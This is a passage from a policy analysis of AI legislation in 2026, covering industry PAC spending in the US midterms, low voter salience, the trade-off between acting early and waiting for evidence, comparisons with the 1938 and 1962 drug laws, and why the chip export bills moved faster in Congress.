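Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that most of the AI and crypto industries' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

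The New York race is equally hard to interpret. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and its candidate still lost, but he began as the underdog and might have done worse without the help. Researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the advertising to estimate its effect.

Candidates whom Leading the Future helps elect may also not vote as its donors want. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

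There is little sign so far that the money has frightened legislators who saw Bores lose. Members of both parties introduced frontier AI bills in the months after his defeat. Leading the Future lost support over the same race, and Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

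Industry money is probably most useful for blocking or weakening a bill, because the bill's supporters must win at every stage and a company needs to win at only one. But legislatures can be slow to act without it. Britain has no frontier AI law, even though it limits what parties and candidates can spend on elections and so has nothing like American super PACs.

### Low salience

In Gallup's September survey, only 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. Leaders can postpone a law more easily when few voters will punish them for it. A lack of voter pressure probably made it easier for Britain's Labour government to delay a manifesto promise for more than two years.

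However, the EU and California passed their laws before AI was a major election issue, so legislatures can act without strong voter interest. That interest may not be enough to get frontier models regulated, either. In November's exit polls, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, and Schumer has promised to make AI a top priority in the new Congress. But WFTV reports that the Democrats' possible first steps include regulating data centres. Voters have made much clearer demands about data centres than about audits, so Congress could respond to public pressure without regulating frontier models.

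### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and it is much harder to change.

Legislatures have serious reasons to wait. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not cover the general-purpose models that now worry legislators most. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Compute thresholds become a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities as algorithms improve. A premature law can also make companies spend money on tests that don't work, and regulators may be reluctant to admit the mistake.

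People who want early action reply that some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights, can't be undone. Companies also hold most of the evidence about their own models, so lawmakers may never see it without a duty to report incidents. Liccardo argues that Congress is repeating the mistake it made with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting.

A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a rule would cost companies $1 billion a year. If the danger it addresses is real, the rule prevents an average of $5 billion of harm a year, a net gain of $4 billion. If the danger isn't real, the rule achieves nothing. Researchers will find out which is true in a year. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. Waiting gives up $4 billion if the danger is real and saves $1 billion if it isn't, so acting now is better when:

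4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 20%

This assumes that legislators respond to the evidence at once. If a mistaken law survived for nine more years, it would cost $10 billion in total. If a needed law took three more years to pass, the public would lose four years of benefits, worth $16 billion. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before acting now is better.

| | A needed law passes at once | A needed law takes three more years |
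|---|---|---|
| Legislators repeal a mistaken law at once | 20% | 6% |
| A mistaken law lasts nine more years | 71% | 38% |

Congress has good reason to wait if bad laws are hard to repeal, but good reason to act now if it would be slow to legislate even once it had the evidence. Both are probably true, because the veto points that delay new laws also make existing ones hard to repeal. An expiry date, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would help by limiting how long a bad law lasts.

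The burden a rule imposes also matters. A duty to report incidents is a light burden and produces evidence, so it is worth adopting even if the danger is fairly unlikely. A ban on training is a much heavier burden and needs stronger evidence. The American state laws fit this reasoning, since they mostly require companies to disclose information.

Uncertain evidence can explain why the laws that passed are mild, but Britain and Congress had much the same evidence as everyone else and passed none, so something else must explain their inaction.

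### What Europe and California had

In both Europe and California, someone with enough power over the agenda kept pushing for a law. Part of the European Commission's job is to propose legislation, and it had a practical reason to want this law, since different AI laws in each member state would divide the single market. Negotiators could also add rules for general-purpose models to a bill already in progress, which is far easier than starting a new one.

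In California, Scott Wiener returned with a milder bill after Governor Newsom vetoed his first. Wiener's party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. The state's legislative calendar also forces decisions, because a bill must pass by the end of the session and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto it.

British ministers control most of Parliament's time, so they can pass a law easily, and almost no law can pass without their support. They may also have had more to lose from a strict law than lawmakers in the EU or California. A developer would be reluctant to give up the EU's 450 million people or move out of California, but Britain is a smaller market, and AISI sees new models only because companies agree to show them. Ministers could reasonably fear that a strict law would make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute, though this is only a guess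 at their motives.

The best explanation for delay in Congress is a combination of many veto points, a president who opposes new rules and, until recently, the small number of voters who cared enough to punish lawmakers for it. Industry lobbying makes each of these obstacles harder to overcome.

### Whether laws follow disasters

Many people expect Congress to act only after a catastrophe, and the history of American drug regulation partly supports this. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one in 1938, the year after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

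The 1962 US drug law is a closer comparison. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill on drug prices and testing in 1961, but it stalled and a Senate committee weakened it. On 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story.

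Kefauver's existing bill shaped the drug law passed after thalidomide. Thalidomide was unsafe, and companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, but the law's main new requirement, which came from Kefauver's bill, was proof that a drug worked. The law also ended a system that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. It left out Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices, which had been among his main aims.

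By 4 December 2026, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Congress had passed no law in response, though some lawmakers had responded. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents, and Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz worked on reviving an AI bill from 2023, according to WLRN. Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim introduced a separate bill on AI risk and security (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus to help Congress respond to future incidents.

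As in 1962, Congress had bills ready in 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been pending since September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft released weeks before the disclosure. But Congress had several rival bills in 2026, whereas attention in 1962 centred on Kefauver's. Kennedy also supported a stronger drug law, while Trump has mostly opposed new AI rules. The FDA already existed in 1962, so Congress did not have to create a regulator.

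The biggest difference may be that the July intrusion had no victims comparable to the children thalidomide harmed, whose photographs newspapers could print. A worse accident might therefore produce a law quickly, but it would be a risky way to get a good one, because legislators tend to focus on the last disaster. A law written after a cyberattack, for example, might do nothing about biological weapons. A disaster also isn't necessary, since Europe and California both passed their laws before the incidents of 2026.

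### Why chip exports moved faster

Congress moved much faster on a related subject. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a business contact close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for China. Her former company, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. On 3 December, 35 days later, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip export bills into the annual defence bill. Eastland describes what they would do:

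- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

None of them was law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

As in 1962, the scandal helped bills that already existed. A House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, Kasanmascheff reports, and the GAIN AI Act had failed the year before. The bills also had support from both parties' House leaders and could be attached to a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. Trump, who had lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, had said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips.

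Nvidia's record lobbying didn't stop the bills, although chip equipment makers won a concession. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned them from servicing some machines in China, and the new version lets them apply for permission. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that it might not be technically possible to track chips. In the week of the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its own chip-tracking software.

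Fear of China makes safety rules harder to pass, but it helped these three bills. The bills would also require much less of American AI developers than safety rules would. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could buy as many chips as before, and the bills would not affect how it tested the models it trained on them.
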